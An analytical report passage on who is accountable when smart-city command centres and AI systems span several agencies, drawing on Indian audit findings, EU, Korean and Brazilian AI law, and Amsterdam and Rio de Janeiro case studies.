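Dehradun is one example of this structure. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report on Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun* records that the state set up the steering committee and the task force in July 2015, almost two years before the city was selected for the mission. The company followed in September 2017, with the commissioner of the surrounding Garhwal division as chair. The advisory forum, which lets the mayor, legislators and residents' associations comment, came 14 months later. Even after the chief secretary intervened, the company withheld planning records from the auditors.

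The system integrator's contract binds only the integrator and the company. Contracts of this kind usually link payment to measurable service levels, such as the share of time the platform is working. The company can therefore deduct money when a server fails, but not when a police station ignores an alert. If the police refuse to open their own system to the platform, the integrator may fairly claim that it couldn't finish the connection. The company's board can make the operating procedure binding on the company's staff and, through the contract, on the integrator's operators. Police officers have to follow it only once their own command issues it as an order. Whether a deadline in the manual binds an agency therefore depends on who signed it.

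*Decoding Digitalization of Urban Governance in India* (Parkar and Purandare, 2023) finds that later strategies, technical standards, assessment scores and new posts such as the city data officer shaped digital work far more than the original guidelines did. Most of these influence cities through rankings and advice, which a police force can disregard. Parkar and Purandare could not verify some components in practice, so they describe them from documents alone.

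### Binding law in late 2026

AI statutes mostly regulate functions, so different parts of the same platform can fall under different rules, or none. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used for emergency dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that this category covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to decide which dispatch comes first, or to triage emergency patients. Software that ranks calls by urgency is therefore high-risk. A model that spots smoke on a camera and shows the picture to an operator probably falls outside this category, unless someone connects it to the dispatch queue.

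The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it would not cover the underpass barrier from the earlier example, even though the ambulance would be just as late.

AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is also high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, includes AI that adjusts traffic lights and AI that links water levels to the control of locks for road traffic during floods. It also includes a traffic-control system that gives some road users priority, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It excludes a platform that only analyses traffic flow and a system that warns grid controllers of a likely outage.

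The Commission's distinction between high-risk AI and other AI is close to the distinction between acting on equipment and only showing information or giving advice, and it is not always convincing. The Commission reasons that a false warning about the grid creates no outage, because a controller still decides what to do. This addresses false alarms but not failures to warn, which matter when operators have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. The Commission also argues that such warnings are one precaution among several, which is a better argument where it is true. Its examples also conflict. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is listed as high-risk, while AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is listed as not high-risk.

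Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the draft guidelines extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On that reading, a city could not avoid the rules by splitting dispatch among five small agents and claiming that none is high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for both categories from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already in service on the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs dispatch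 software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The same regulation rewrote the definition of a safety component after the Commission had published its draft guidelines in May, so the classification of some examples may change.

Some of the Act's prohibitions already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. The ban does not cover reading number plates to find a car, because that is not biometric identification.

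When the high-risk rules apply, the body using a system (the "deployer" in the Act) will have to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to exercise it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. People seriously affected by an AI-based decision will be able to demand an explanation from the deployer, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. A patient whose call the software ranked low could therefore ask the ambulance service why, but a driver diverted by AI-controlled traffic lights could not use the same provision.

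The Act partly addresses the problem of systems with components from many firms. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a city buys a car-counting tool and uses it to prioritise ambulances, the city becomes the provider. The original seller must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that buyers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaching these duties. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its own public authorities can be fined.

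The AI Act has no special rule for several agencies that deploy one system together, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one for personal data. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, bodies that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who performs which duty and tell people the essence of the agreement, but people may exercise their rights against any of the controllers. A person harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for the damage, and that controller can then recover a share from the others. A separate directive has a similar rule on joint control for police work.

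This solves the problem of many hands well, because the injured person doesn't have to work out who did what, but it covers only harm from unlawful data processing. If the regional health department in the underpass example had shared its ambulance locations, it and the command centre might have been joint controllers. A patient could then have complained to either about a leak, but could not have used the GDPR to claim for six minutes lost behind a barrier. Data protection law also gives a department a legitimate reason to ask what its data will be used for before connecting it, so departments that withhold data are sometimes complying with the law.

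Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties such as risk management, human oversight and documentation on operators of "high-impact" AI, and its definition of an operator can include public bodies. The high-impact fields it lists include energy, drinking water, transport, and biometric analysis for criminal investigations. Unlike EU law, it does not name emergency dispatch. The government promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

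Korea's Personal Information Protection Act sets the main limits on the country's public cameras. Agencies may install cameras in public places only for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, protecting facilities and managing traffic. They may not redirect a camera for an unrelated purpose or record sound. A city that wants to reuse a parking camera to detect fights therefore needs a legal basis for the new use. The Act also lets people object to some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation, but not when administrative agencies issue those decisions under Korea's general law on administration. A separate statute sets duties to prepare for disasters, and Korean courts have had to apply it to individual officials.

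Brazil's AI legislation, Bill 2338 of 2023, passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text treats setting priorities for emergency services as high-risk, much as the EU does, but it creates no duties unless it becomes law. A resident of Rio de Janeiro can already rely on the constitution, which makes public bodies liable, without proof of fault, for damage their agents cause in the course of their work. The public body can recover the money from an official who acted negligently or on purpose. Brazil's data protection law also provides for review of fully automated decisions, but it exempts processing done solely for public security.

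### Remedies and how far anyone has tried them

Several proposals would clarify responsibility before an AI agent acts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends that an organisation restrict in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, make named people accountable for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends testing, monitoring and a clear division of responsibilities with suppliers. For example, an agent at the underpass could read the water sensor and draft a warning to the bus company on its own, but would need an officer's approval to close the road.

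These precautions are sensible, and many are already ordinary practice in computer security. But the framework is voluntary guidance, written mainly for organisations that deploy their own agents and can decide what those agents may do. A municipal company can limit the tasks its agent sends to a state police force, but only the police can decide which tasks their officers must accept.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further with their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not whose legal authority it is using or whether anyone validly granted it. Their design would work roughly as follows:

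1. An independent registry lists the agent and ties it to at least one identified legal person, such as a company or public body.
2. That person's limits on the agent go into a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with a part that software can evaluate.
3. When the agent tries to act, the system checks the action against the instrument and the law in force at that moment.
4. The system records the result, and the responsible person can revoke the agent's authority.

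For the underpass, the registry would show that the agent belonged to the special-purpose company. The agent's instrument might let it lower a barrier for 30 minutes but not instruct a police patrol. An attempt to instruct the patrol would fail the check and leave a record. This would have saved investigators some of the work of finding out who had authorised what.

Existing law can handle part of this. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that deployers can't use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because it is a foreseeable risk of deployment. The Air Canada case involved one airline and one chatbot, so identifying the defendant didn't require a registry. The case for AULA is stronger where agents from several organisations act on each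 other's messages and the sequence of events is hard to reconstruct.

A machine-readable limit can only express authority that somebody already has. If no statute lets a municipal company command the police, encoding the company's instructions will not give it that power. The people who write the rules must also decide in advance how terms such as "urgent" or "reasonable" apply, which shifts still more discretion to them. AULA remains a proposal. It lists legislation and empirical validation among its open questions, and participants outside the framework among its limits. A police force that declined to join would be one of those participants.

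A shared decision log is a more modest option. Every agency would hold the same record of what the platform sent, who received it, what they decided and why. Recording the reasons is the useful addition. If a police officer declined a road closure, the log would show whether the officer gave a reason, such as every patrol being at a fire. British emergency services already have joint guidance under which commanders from different services record their shared decisions and the reasons for them. Extending this practice to a platform's tasks would require agreement among the agencies but no new registry. The main risk is that officials may write as little as possible because they know other agencies will read the log.

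Logs help investigators more than residents, who also need a way to object. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of contestable AI that requires a system to be open to human intervention throughout its life, with a procedure connecting the people it affects to the people who control it. The paper also draws on Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, and a justification, which defends the result by standards outside the system. An appeal needs both. For example, a parking officer can explain that the camera read the plate correctly but be unable to justify fining someone who was waiting at a red light.

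Amsterdam has a working appeal route of this kind for parking. Cars with cameras photograph number plates, and software checks the plates against a national register of parking rights. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector at the private operator checks four photographs for special circumstances, such as unloading. If in doubt, the inspector can send a colleague to look. The municipal tax authority then sends the fine. The owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

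The process involves a contractor, a national database and a municipal authority, but the driver doesn't have to work out what each one did, because one body issues the fine and there is one place to challenge it. The arrangement is less simple when the same cars look for stolen vehicles and vehicles sought by the police or prosecutors. A match can lead a national vehicle-crime unit to take action, but the appeal website is for fines.

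Alfrink and colleagues tested a more ambitious design, but only by showing a concept video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. The interviews raised three difficulties: who would represent residents, how the process would fit with existing democratic institutions, and whether the city had enough capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly. No resident used the design to contest a decision, so the study is evidence about officials' expectations. Most of a command centre's decisions do not reach residents as letters naming the responsible agency. Before residents could contest a road closure or a late pump crew, the agencies would have to agree which of them would receive the complaint and have the power to fix the problem.

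## What auditors and cross-city comparisons found in India

The best public evidence of what Indian departments did with their command centres in practice comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the constitutional officer who audits central and state government spending. The auditor's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* (2025) covers the seven smart cities of Karnataka, a southern state. *Performance Audit of Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun*, also by the auditor, examines the capital of the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand in more detail.

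The platforms in these audits mostly showed information or recorded work. Detection software identified number plates and red-light violations, but police officers issued the fines. The main exception is traffic signals that adjust their own timing. The audits are therefore good evidence on whether departments shared data and used the tools they received, but not on whether departments would obey an AI system, because these platforms gave few orders.

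### How the auditors work

In Karnataka, the auditors began in May 2022 by meeting with the state's urban development department to explain their scope and methods. They then read files at the state secretariat, the agency that manages the mission, and all seven smart-city companies. They chose 187 of the 645 projects by stratified random sampling. They sent officials written questions and inspected sites with company staff, which makes it hard for a company to dispute later what was there. They discussed the findings with the department at a closing meeting in April 2025. The report includes the state's reply under most findings, often followed by the auditors' reasons for rejecting it. The Dehradun audit followed a similar routine but covered all 22 of the city's projects.

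The Karnataka report goes to the state's governor, to be presented to the legislature. In Bovens's terms, officials have informed the auditors and debated with them. But the auditors can only recommend, so any consequences depend on the government and the legislators. The process is also slow, with almost three years between the first meeting in Karnataka and the last.

The replies are probably the most valuable part of the audits, since there is little reason to doubt an official who concedes a point in writing. But they come from the state government or the smart-city company, not from the police commanders and waste contractors who also appear in the files. The audits are therefore much better evidence that a department did not cooperate than of why it didn't.

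### Withholding in Hubballi-Dharwad

The smart-city company in Hubballi-Dharwad, a twin city in northern Karnataka, wanted its centre to combine information from the transport, water, fire and police departments. The police already had their own surveillance system, and according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the company wrote to them several times about connecting it, without success. The city's bus rapid transit system didn't provide the locations of its cameras or data on its routes and stations, so its cameras and transport management system weren't connected either.

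The state government gave two reasons: some departments' systems were not ready, and others were unwilling, for security reasons, to provide information or an API (an interface that lets one program request data from another). Only the second group was withholding data by choice, since the first had no means of making the link. The audit doesn't match the reasons to the departments, though security is a more plausible reason for the police than for the bus service.

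This reply is odd coming from the state government, because the police answer to it. The government could have ordered them to open their system or declared their security concerns justified. It did neither, and described the refusal as if it had no say in the matter. The auditors blamed an "absence of interdepartmental coordination", which describes a failure without naming anyone who should have acted. Thompson found the same fault in the commission on the September 2001 attacks. It would be more precise to say that the police did not agree to a connection and nobody above them decided whether they had to.

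The police may have had a good case for refusing, because footage can identify victims and informants, and an integrator's employees often staff the control room. A written refusal with reasons would have let a minister or legislator judge this, but the company had only its own letters on file.

Counting unconnected systems would also overstate how often their owners refused to connect them. Hubballi-Dharwad's street lights were missing from the platform because a public-private project to install LED lamps never materialised. The disaster management system, energy meters and health kiosks were missing too, and nothing in the audit suggests that their owners had refused.

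In New Delhi, the police do share their cameras. From its control room, the New Delhi Municipal Council monitors 276 cameras that the Delhi Police installed and 214 that belong to the public works department, according to IANS's *NDMC V-C Kuljeet Singh Chahal keeps eye on services from Command Centre* (2026). Together they make up 58% of the cameras the control room uses to monitor roads. That figure comes from an official statement issued before an international summit, when agencies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, but it does show that police ownership of cameras does not in itself prevent sharing.

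### Non-use of waste tools

Dehradun has the clearest case of a department receiving a working tool and not using it. *Project Management and Execution*, the chapter on individual projects in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's Dehradun audit, describes a module that the company had its integrator build to monitor refuse collection in real time. GPS devices would track the vehicles, crews would scan a tag or code at each house, and sensors would measure how full the bins were. The equipment also included a face-recognition device. The module would show managers which streets a crew had missed, and the managers would decide what to do about it.

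The module cost ₹4.55 crore (a crore is 10 million) and went live on 15 March 2022. The municipal corporation, which is responsible for the city's waste, did not use it. The company wrote to the corporation in April and December 2022, urging it to use the module. The auditors found no use since the launch in the module's own reports on vehicles, trips and weights, which are strong evidence because they don't depend on anyone's recollection. At the closing meeting in June 2024, the state promised further correspondence and offered to change the module if the corporation proposed changes, but the module was still unused in February 2025.

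Nobody recorded the corporation's reasons. They may have been that the module would have exposed missed collections, or that it didn't suit the way the corporation's contractors worked. Another purchase in the same city makes the second explanation plausible. The corporation asked for 20 electric carts for collecting waste, and the company supplied them, but all 20 were idle when the auditors inspected them in November 2023. The contractors said that charging the batteries cost too much and that the bins were too small. So asking a department what it wants may not be enough when another firm's workers will do the job.

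Sometimes a department is right not to use what it is offered. Dehradun's company spent ₹2.62 crore on 50 air-quality sensors without consulting the state pollution control board, which already had four monitoring stations in the city. In October 2020 the board pointed out that the sensors could measure only six of the twelve pollutants in the national standard, but the company installed them the following month. The sensors added nothing to the air-quality figures on the city's message boards, which still came from the pollution control board.

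The Karnataka audit's own data partly contradict its broader conclusion about waste tools. The auditors wrote that the responsible department had not used the tools in any of the four cities that had them (Belagavi, Hubballi-Dharwad, Mangaluru and Shivamogga), so ₹15.43 crore had been wasted. A few lines later, they recorded that Belagavi's corporation had taken over its system and was using it. Crews there scanned between 62,894 and 81,923 of the 112,704 household tags in May 2024, which the auditors give as 55% to 72%. The table combines the two audits' findings on each city.

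| City | Evidence on the use of waste tools |
|---|---|
| Dehradun | No use from March 2022 to February 2025 |
| Belagavi | Crews scanned 55–72% of household tags in May 2024, but none of the 138 GPS devices on waste vehicles was live that July |
| Mangaluru | GPS live on 114 of 118 waste vehicles in May 2024 |
| Hubballi-Dharwad | 212,134 of 300,000 purchased tags fitted to properties |
| Shivamogga | Unclear: one passage says the centre went live in March 2023, another that it had yet to |
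| Bengaluru | Dropped from the project before launch |

It is wrong to call the platform unused in Belagavi, and doubtful in Mangaluru. Belagavi's crews scanned most houses while their vehicle tracking wasn't working, so a single department can use one part of a tool and abandon another. However, a manager looking at the platform can't tell whether an unread tag means that the crew missed the house or that it collected the refuse without scanning.

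When a tool goes unused, its builder and its user can each blame the other. Hubballi-Dharwad's company spent ₹3.05 crore equipping a hospital with remote consultations, electronic records and a medicine vending machine, which patients hardly used. The state replied that the company had equipped the hospital and trained its staff as agreed, and that use of the system "did not come under its purview". This is a fair reading of the company's role, but it means that neither body had to explain why the city bought something that doctors and patients didn't want.

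In March 2021 Mangaluru's police commissioner complained that the first batch of cameras was outdated and typical of those in homes and shops, and recommended a better type for reading number plates. The company left the recommendation out of its next tender. The auditors found the new cameras installed but not in use. The state replied that the police had checked the system and that it would go live once drivers could pay fines online. Both accounts may be true, but a department has less reason to rely on equipment when the company buying it has ignored its advice.

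### Replacement in Bengaluru

Bengaluru's command centre lost waste management, although no department refused an order. The city corporation decided in January 2021 to create a separate company for solid waste, and the state ordered its creation on 5 March. On 24 March, the smart-city company awarded a contract for a command centre with waste monitoring as a major component. The waste company was formed in May. In January 2022, the smart-city company paid the integrator ₹1.85 crore for planning the waste component, and three months later it removed that component from the project.

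This is replacement, in which a function leaves the platform because another body takes it over. The auditors criticised the timing, since the smart-city company signed the contract 19 days after the state's order. They did not object to having a separate waste company, which may well be good for accountability. Residents with uncollected refuse can complain to a body whose only job is waste. But coordination becomes harder, because the control room can no longer count on seeing where the lorries are when a street floods, unless the new company agrees to share that information.

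### Broken devices and unreliable reports

Departments have less reason to use a platform if its equipment doesn't work. Dehradun's contract with its integrator, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, required field devices to be available at least 97% of the time each month. On 7 November 2023 the auditors and a company representative inspected ten kinds of device. The results for seven of them were as follows.

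| Device | Installed | Working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 517 | 505 | 98% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Number-plate readers | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Emergency call boxes | 107 | 60 | 56% |
| Message boards | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Red-light violation detectors | 105 | 56 | 53% |
| Traffic sensors | 76 | 21 | 28% |

A single inspection can't prove a breach of a monthly average, but most of these shortfalls are far too large for that to matter. Across all ten kinds of device, 76% worked, but the share falls to 54% without the cameras. The control room could watch the city well enough, but only slightly more than half of the emergency buttons for residents worked.

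The traffic sensors matter most for the question of authority because Dehradun's adaptive traffic control is the one clear case in the city's centre of a platform acting directly on equipment. It changes signal timing according to demand without waiting for an operator. If the signals depended on these sensors, nearly three-quarters of their inputs were missing.

The integrator was not responsible for much of this. The company's management told the auditors that workers had unexpectedly dismantled devices at various places. The auditors found that road works had removed equipment after the centre opened, and that 16 of the affected junctions lay on the route of the company's own Smart Road project. The company, as the integrator's client, could hardly penalise it for equipment that the company's own project had removed. Taking down and reinstalling the equipment at those 16 junctions would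 cost about ₹7 million.

Dehradun planned to manage disasters from its centre, but the centre also went live without a backup site, so a disaster could have disabled it. It shares a building with the state data centre in an earthquake-prone area, and cloudbursts caused flood-like conditions nearby in August 2021 and August 2023. The state told the auditors that it had moved a server to Bengaluru as a backup, but they found that the server was there to support a new civil code.

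An audit of another state raises the more serious possibility that a platform's own records are inaccurate. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Smart City Mission in Haryana* covers Faridabad, a city near Delhi whose command centre opened with 1,486 cameras at 168 junctions. On 26 October 2023 the auditors checked 25 of those junctions. Every junction they checked had at least one camera that was not working, and 12 had no working cameras. The command centre's report for the same day listed all the cameras they had checked as fully functional.

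The police had noticed the same problem a year earlier. In October 2022, a deputy commissioner wrote to the company that officers had found 233 working cameras, while its report listed 695. The auditors found no reply on file. The state argued that the reporting system was fully automated, so there was "no reason to suspect" its authenticity. That does not explain why the report listed broken cameras as working.

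Faridabad's report gives reason to doubt that a platform's log will solve the problem of many hands. After a crash at one of those junctions, an investigator might find a record that the camera was working but no footage from it. A hurried investigator might then suspect whoever had access to the video, when the record itself is more suspect. The letter from the police also shows that departments form their own view of a platform, and officers who have counted the dead cameras will not wait for the control room to tell them what is happening.

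### Who ran the companies

Mission rules required a full-time chief executive, but none of the seven Karnataka companies had one continuously. All seven command centres also opened late.

| City | Delay in opening the centre | Longest gap without a full-time chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Tumakuru | 10 months | 11 months |
| Belagavi | 1 year 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Shivamogga | 1 year 10 months | 5 years |
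| Bengaluru | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 7 months |
| Hubballi-Dharwad | 2 years 3 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Mangaluru | 2 years 9 months | At least 2 years 2 months |
| Davanagere | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months |

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India linked the vacancies to slow projects in general, which is reasonable, but the figures for the command centres only weakly support that link. Tumakuru had the shortest vacancy and the shortest delay. But Shivamogga, which went five years without a full-time chief executive, still opened its centre sooner relative to schedule than Davanagere did. Seven cities are too few to establish whether the link holds, and their contracts began at different times.

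The vacancies probably did more damage to accountability. The auditors noted that the roles of municipal commissioner and head of the company can conflict when one person holds both. For example, if the corporation ignores the company's waste tool, the official who should complain is also the one who would receive the complaint. The companies also had less power than they appeared to. The national template let a company "approve and sanction" projects, but in every Karnataka city except Bengaluru the founding documents only let it "get approval and sanction". The state gave the companies full powers over contract changes and extensions in December 2022 and withdrew them in July 2023.

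In Dehradun, the district magistrate (another name for the collector) served as chief executive throughout, as an extra duty. Six people held the post in seven spells between August 2017 and September 2024, one lasting about ten weeks, according to *Governance Framework*, the management chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's audit. The district magistrate also heads the district's disaster authority, so one person in Dehradun had about as much authority as the Indian system allows. The waste module still lay idle; emergency powers do not help with routine refuse collection.

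The committees above the company did no better. The state steering committee met 17 times between July 2017 and March 2023. The inter-departmental task force included the district's police chief and the municipal commissioner, but the order that created it did not define its role, and the auditors judged it "a mere formality". The government replied that coordination had broken down at lower levels, not at the top. That may be true, but both bodies existed so that senior officials could deal with such breakdowns.

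Contractors were easier to hold to account, at least on paper. In Bengaluru, Fluentgrid won a ₹95.99 crore contract in March 2021 to deliver the command centre in eight months. The client company extended the deadline four times, partly because it had not decided where the centre would be. In January 2023 it notified Fluentgrid of a ₹2.92 crore penalty, calculated from the rates in the contract. The client's board refused to waive the penalty that November. Four months later it approved a "nominal" charge of ₹2,000 a day for a further extension. The state put the total charge at ₹783,000, less than 3% of the original penalty.

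Some reduction could have been fair, since part of the delay was the city's fault, but it should have separated the contractor's delay from the city's and applied the contractual rate to the contractor's share. The auditors saw no justification for a flat daily charge and never learned how much the company had collected. If the company doesn't enforce the contract against the integrator, no one else can.

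The date a city declares its centre live is evidence that a room was running, but not that it had the systems its designers intended. Another contract ran late in Karnataka, which hired a contractor in March 2019 to build a shared data centre and operations platform for five of its cities within nine months. By May 2024 the contractor had still not finished, and Cisco had announced that it would stop selling the software on which the platform depended. All five cities had declared their centres live by then.

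### Benefits, and what spending audits miss

The Dehradun auditors also recorded successes. During the Covid-19 pandemic the command centre housed a war room with a mapping tool, a 24-hour helpline and a state-wide system for issuing electronic travel passes. During a dengue outbreak in autumn 2023 it helped patients obtain blood and platelets. Staff used camera footage to give the police 748 leads, including one that helped find a missing child. Traffic police issued 173,618 fines for violations that the system had detected, and collected ₹5.05 crore. In a similarly favourable account published by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank, Rumi Aijaz credits the centres with saving city agencies time and resources.

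Each of these successes relied on an authority with the power to act. In the pandemic, the district magistrate had emergency powers. With leads and fines, the centre supplies information to a police force that already has the power and the motive to act on it. The waste module, by contrast, required a department to change its daily routine to support a dashboard run by someone else. A few examples from one city can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a centre does best when it helps an agency with work the agency already wants to do.

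Dehradun's water supply supports the same conclusion. In a separate project, a contractor automated the city's tube wells, tanks and pumps, so software ran the equipment directly. The water utility signed the contract alongside the company and the contractor, whose payment depended on how much electricity it saved. Between May and December 2023 the power bill was ₹27.65 crore, 30% less than the estimated ₹39.62 crore without the project, though that estimate deserves some caution. Even so, the utility had agreed to the terms before work began, whereas the company was still writing to the municipal corporation about waste nine months after the launch.

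The auditors' evidence does not cover individual decisions. They recorded that the centre produced 748 leads, but not how many helped solve a case or how many the police would have found anyway. None of the audits traces a flood alert from the sensor to the pump. The audits can show that a camera worked, but they don't show whether anyone was watching the feed, whether the operator called the right agency, or whether that agency came.

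The auditors had little to audit on this point. In Karnataka, consultants had written impact assessments for 356 of 562 completed projects, but the auditors found that none compared the results with the goals the city had set. The Haryana companies had commissioned no impact assessments. Auditors could fill part of this gap by drawing a random sample of, say, 100 alerts and tracing who received each one, when they replied and what they did. They could do this without a new legal theory, but they would need the police and whoever holds the logs to cooperate.

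Auditors also judge spending against the mission's rules, so they count an idle device as waste even when a department had good reason to reject it, as with the air-quality sensors. Their reports give precise sums of money but can be vague about who was responsible. The Dehradun report recommends that "responsibility should be fixed" for unplanned spending without saying on whom. The management accepted all twelve of the report's recommendations, and this one may have been easier to accept because it didn't name anyone.

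### Comparing all 100 cities

Audits from three states can't represent the whole country, and auditors look for problems. Praharaj compared patterns of investment and implementation across all 100 centres. City size strongly affected whether a city adopted its centre widely and carried the project out successfully. Cities prioritised transport technology, surveillance and utilities over social and environmental aims. Praharaj also found that the way cities govern the centres encourages greater corporate control of public affairs and makes the organisations more complicated to manage.

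The housing ministry's evidence to Parliament's Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs is consistent with the effect of size. Eight of the 20 worst-performing cities across the mission were in the north-east, where the ministry said local bodies lacked the capacity for such large programmes and had cut their budgets roughly in half in response. The audits should therefore not be read as describing the weakest cities, since Bengaluru, whose project lost its waste component and opened late, is among the largest cities in India.

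The audits also fit the finding on corporate control, but "control" may mean either influence over the system or authority over the agencies that use it. Private integrators build and run the centres, so they influence which data the city collects and hold much of the technical knowledge. The ministry confirmed to the committee that integrators were operating the centres under maintenance contracts. In Bengaluru the integrator also faced little penalty for being late. However, the audits contain no case of a contractor directing a police force or a water utility. Data on investment can show how dependent a city is on a supplier, but not whether the supplier decides how officials respond to an event.

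The ministry compares the centres using a maturity assessment, which cities score themselves. A ministry official told the committee that it covers operations, governance, how many departments have joined and how well developed the operating procedures are. It is a sensible checklist, and a city that fills it in honestly will learn which procedures are missing. But it is weak evidence for outsiders, because the body that built the centre is in effect scoring its own work.

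In Faridabad, the junctions that the auditors checked would have passed the 90% threshold for full marks if the company had relied on its centre's report of 26 October 2023, although none was fully working. The scoring can also mark down the wrong body. If the police refuse to connect their cameras, the smart-city company gets the lower score and the police lose nothing. Praharaj at least assessed the cities from outside, and the auditors counted cameras at the roadside. The inspection is better evidence of whether a centre works than either score or investment data, but it covers far fewer places.

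### Who pays and who owns the centres now

Central funding ended with the mission on 31 March 2025. The ministry had told the committee that each company's shareholders (the state and the municipality) would decide whether the company continued. Once the integrators' contracts ended, municipalities or the companies would maintain the centres in coordination with the departments. The ministry estimated that about a third of cities had good business plans for maintaining them. One source of income was a share of traffic fines, which the ministry said Bhopal and the state of Gujarat had begun to provide.

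Fines are unlikely to cover the operating costs of Dehradun's centre, as the city had not adopted any revenue plan two years after the centre opened. The traffic police collected roughly ₹1.7 crore a year through the system over about three years. After cuts, the integrator's contract provided for operating costs of about ₹12 crore a year. This is far above the ₹2–3 crore a year that Chatterjee reported as the usual cost of a centre, perhaps because the contract covers equipment across the city as well as the control room. Even if the police handed over all the fines, they would cover only about a seventh of the ₹12 crore. Relying on fines would also give a centre a financial reason to prioritise monitoring red lights over monitoring drains.

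In July 2026, the Hindustan Times' *Smart City Mission funds likely to run out by September, hubs under strain* (2026) described the network of centres as under severe strain. That warning doesn't show that any centre closed in September. New Delhi's was in use on 11 September, with 50 staff working around the clock, but it belongs to the council of the national capital and is a poor guide to smaller cities.

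Responsibility has moved to the municipalities in at least some places. Nikale, in *Nashik*, reported in October 2026 that the city's municipal corporation must now operate, maintain and repair what the mission built there, and enter it in its accounts. Entering it in the accounts may be difficult, because auditors in Karnataka had listed infrastructure missing from the accounts among the problems at four smart-city companies. In Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar, in the same state as Nashik, the corporation inherited a burden of ₹35 crore from unfinished projects, according to a Marathi-language report by Pudhari News.

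Municipal ownership could make accountability simpler. An elected council can question its own commissioner about an idle waste module more easily than it can question a company in which it holds half the shares. The municipal corporation both pays for the module and is supposed to use it, so it has a reason to repair or remove it. But the police remain outside the council's control, and a municipality short of money has even less to offer them for their data than a company with a central grant had.

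In some cities the transfer is incomplete. Pimpri-Chinchwad's company, which had carried out works worth about ₹1,379 crore, was due to close on 31 March 2026. Six months later the winding-up had stalled, as कांबळे (Kamble) reported in Marathi. The ministry had assured the committee that a company's board would settle any conflict over jurisdiction in its command centre, which was never realistic for conflicts involving the police. Once a company closes, it no longer has a board to settle them, and the municipality has to establish who now holds the company's operating procedures, contracts and logs.

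## What interviews and observation found in Rio de Janeiro

The Indian audits show which devices worked and which letters went unanswered, but little about how people in a control room deal with each other. Researchers in Rio de Janeiro learned more about this by interviewing people who had built or run the city's operations centre, the Centro de Operações Rio (COR). One research team included a member of COR's staff. The researchers describe a room where about 30 agencies share information and nobody can order another agency to act. The usual result is absorption, in which an agency takes a request into its own chain of command and decides for itself.

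### From a flood to a control room

The rains of 5 and 6 April 2010 killed 66 people in the city and affected about 10,800, according to Pinto and Castro (2022) in *Os desastres climáticos e a coordenação de políticas públicas municipais*. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, asked residents to stay at home. IBM had already arranged a workshop with the city for May, on subjects such as tourism, transport and health. Freitas and Nogueira (2020), in *Rio de Janeiro como Cidade Inteligente*, quote an IBM employee who remembered Paes telling everyone to drop those subjects because the city wanted to discuss emergencies.

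IBM helped to design and install the centre, which opened that December. Both partners had other motives. Rio was due to host the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, and the centre also met demands from the International Olympic Committee. IBM wanted to show its products in a city that would get international attention. These motives help to explain why the designers put a press room on a mezzanine above the control room, though they don't make the centre any less useful in a storm.

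Most of the agencies in the room are municipal, including the traffic company, the refuse company, the municipal guard, civil defence and the foundation that stabilises hillsides. Private electricity, gas, metro and train companies also take part. About 400 people work there in three shifts. Pinto and Castro point out gaps in participation. For example, the gas company takes part, but the state's energy and sanitation regulator does not.

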